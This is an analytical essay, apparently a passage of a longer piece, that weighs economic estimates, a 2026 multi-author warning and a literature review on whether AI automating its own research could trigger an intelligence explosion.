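In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. They name several people, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Ryan Greenblatt, who say that AI contributes to research on its own but takes only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach two metres will pick the lower branches quickly and then stop. The harvest speeds up for a while, and someone who watched only the first hour might expect that pace to continue.

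An advocate can correctly answer that each new model can solve harder problems. But the argument then depends on how much harder those problems are and how many of them there are, and a count of the problems solved so far provides neither figure.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the added research improves the software again. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%.

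The returns to research, *r*, were assumed to be 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Research effort then has to double whenever software efficiency doubles. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index, so each point has to add about 15% to research effort.

Nobody has measured how much each additional point in a model's score helps engineers. The nine economists made a rough estimate from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The economists conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

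In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, 9% a point corresponds to a *k* of about 0.56. Software would progress about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without AI's help, but there would be no runaway. If the true gain in productivity were twofold, *k* would be about 0.28 and software would progress 1.4 times as fast.

The conclusion depends heavily on *r*, and the table shows how the required gain changes with it. The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three fields of AI research. The value 2.1 follows from tenfold software progress a year, the highest estimate that the nine economists list.

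| *r* | Extra research effort needed per point | Is a fourfold gain in productivity enough (9% a point)? | Is a twofold gain enough (4% a point)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | no | no |
| 1.2 | 13% | no | no |
| 1.9 | 8% | yes | no |
| 2.1 | 7% | yes | no |

The fourfold gain is almost certainly too high, as the nine economists acknowledge. It is engineers' estimate of the gain on their own tasks, and research also needs computing for experiments, which AI doesn't increase. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over all 16 points. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, above even the highest threshold in the table.

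OpenAI's use of agents is growing rapidly, so research effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year. If software doesn't improve correspondingly faster, *r* is lower than the economists assumed and the threshold is higher.

The calculation therefore gives a critic good grounds to say that nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration, but not that one is far off. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the estimate very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback, while others use it only for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. AI companies clearly have some feedback, but evidence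 of it doesn't establish that growth is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to a Singularity. The nine economists distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become superb at programming and mathematics, where it can check its answers, but be much worse at work that needs slow or expensive experiments. It might also speed up only some parts of AI development, and the slower parts would then soon end the acceleration.

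### The warning of September 2026

The best-known recent case for an intelligence explosion is the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, on 28 September 2026. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (5 October 2026).

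Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth. They argue that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them, while companies now employ only thousands. If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

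They acknowledge several possible obstacles. They think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but they call the data limited. The evidence on computing power is mixed. How much a shortage of data would matter depends on the field, because answers come faster in mathematics and programming than in biology. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence about processes that simply take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At that rate, a company can train at most four successive generations a year, however many researchers it has, unless it finds ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

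The paper says that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it. It bases this on the calculation by Cunningham and his colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Pachocki and Clark can see unpublished data, so they may have signed on the basis of more evidence than the published figures provide. They also work for companies that benefit when people believe AI will soon be enormously powerful.

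Most of Chan and colleagues' recommendations make sense even if an intelligence explosion has only a modest probability. They want governments to require companies to report how much research AI does, to prepare ways of slowing an explosion, and to plan for its effects. Their reasons are that the stakes are high and that it may be too late to prepare once an explosion has begun. This is an argument about the practical burden of proof.

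The forecast that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years is a stronger claim and needs stronger support. It rests partly on extrapolations, which the forecasters call tentative, that AI would be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. These again extend a trend from a short period, and the trend concerns the length of projects, not the quality of their results.

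### Loops that people still check

Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,250 papers and came to a more sceptical view. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also changes the standard or the way it improves. A program that rewrites its code until it passes a set of tests is bounded, while Good's explosion would be open-ended.

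Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the review are about bounded self-refinement, usually with people auditing the results. The review concludes that wherever anyone can measure open-ended self-improvement, it is still limited by factors such as computing power and the need to check results. In one study, nine language models revised their own literary translations, and style improved much more than accuracy. Another found that without outside feedback, models largely could not correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

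Choosing what to work on is harder still, because a test can show whether an answer is right but not whether the question was worth asking. Chen and colleagues see this as a separate reason why people remain involved.

The review is good evidence that published methods don't produce runaway self-improvement on their own. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because outsiders know only what those companies choose to publish. A company that had built an open-ended system might well keep it secret, so neither side should be very surprised that no paper describes one. The field is also extremely young. Three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, and the limit they show may not hold for long.

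### Observations that would favour one side

A year in which the leading companies stopped adding computers would be a much better test than another year of growth. By the figures above, software that kept tripling in efficiency would add about seven points a year to Epoch's index, and probably fewer if better software depends on bigger experiments. If AI's improvement of its own software had become self-sustaining, the index could keep rising by 15 points or more a year. An advocate of a software explosion should expect that larger rise once AI does most of the research, while a critic who thinks computing is the bottleneck should find it very surprising. Electricity shortages or more cancelled data centres might create the conditions for this test.

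The critic should expect AI's share of research to keep rising without much effect on the pace. The critic's view would gain support if Claude led 90% of Anthropic's research for two years and Anthropic's models still improved no faster than more computing and staff would explain. That result would be likely if the remaining 10% contained the difficult part, or if the extra work found only easy improvements, but very unlikely if automating research set off an explosion. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling so far, which is slight evidence for the critic's view, but a share of 26% is too low for a real test.

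Outsiders can't make either observation without knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. The nine economists found no public data on how much any company spends on the agents.
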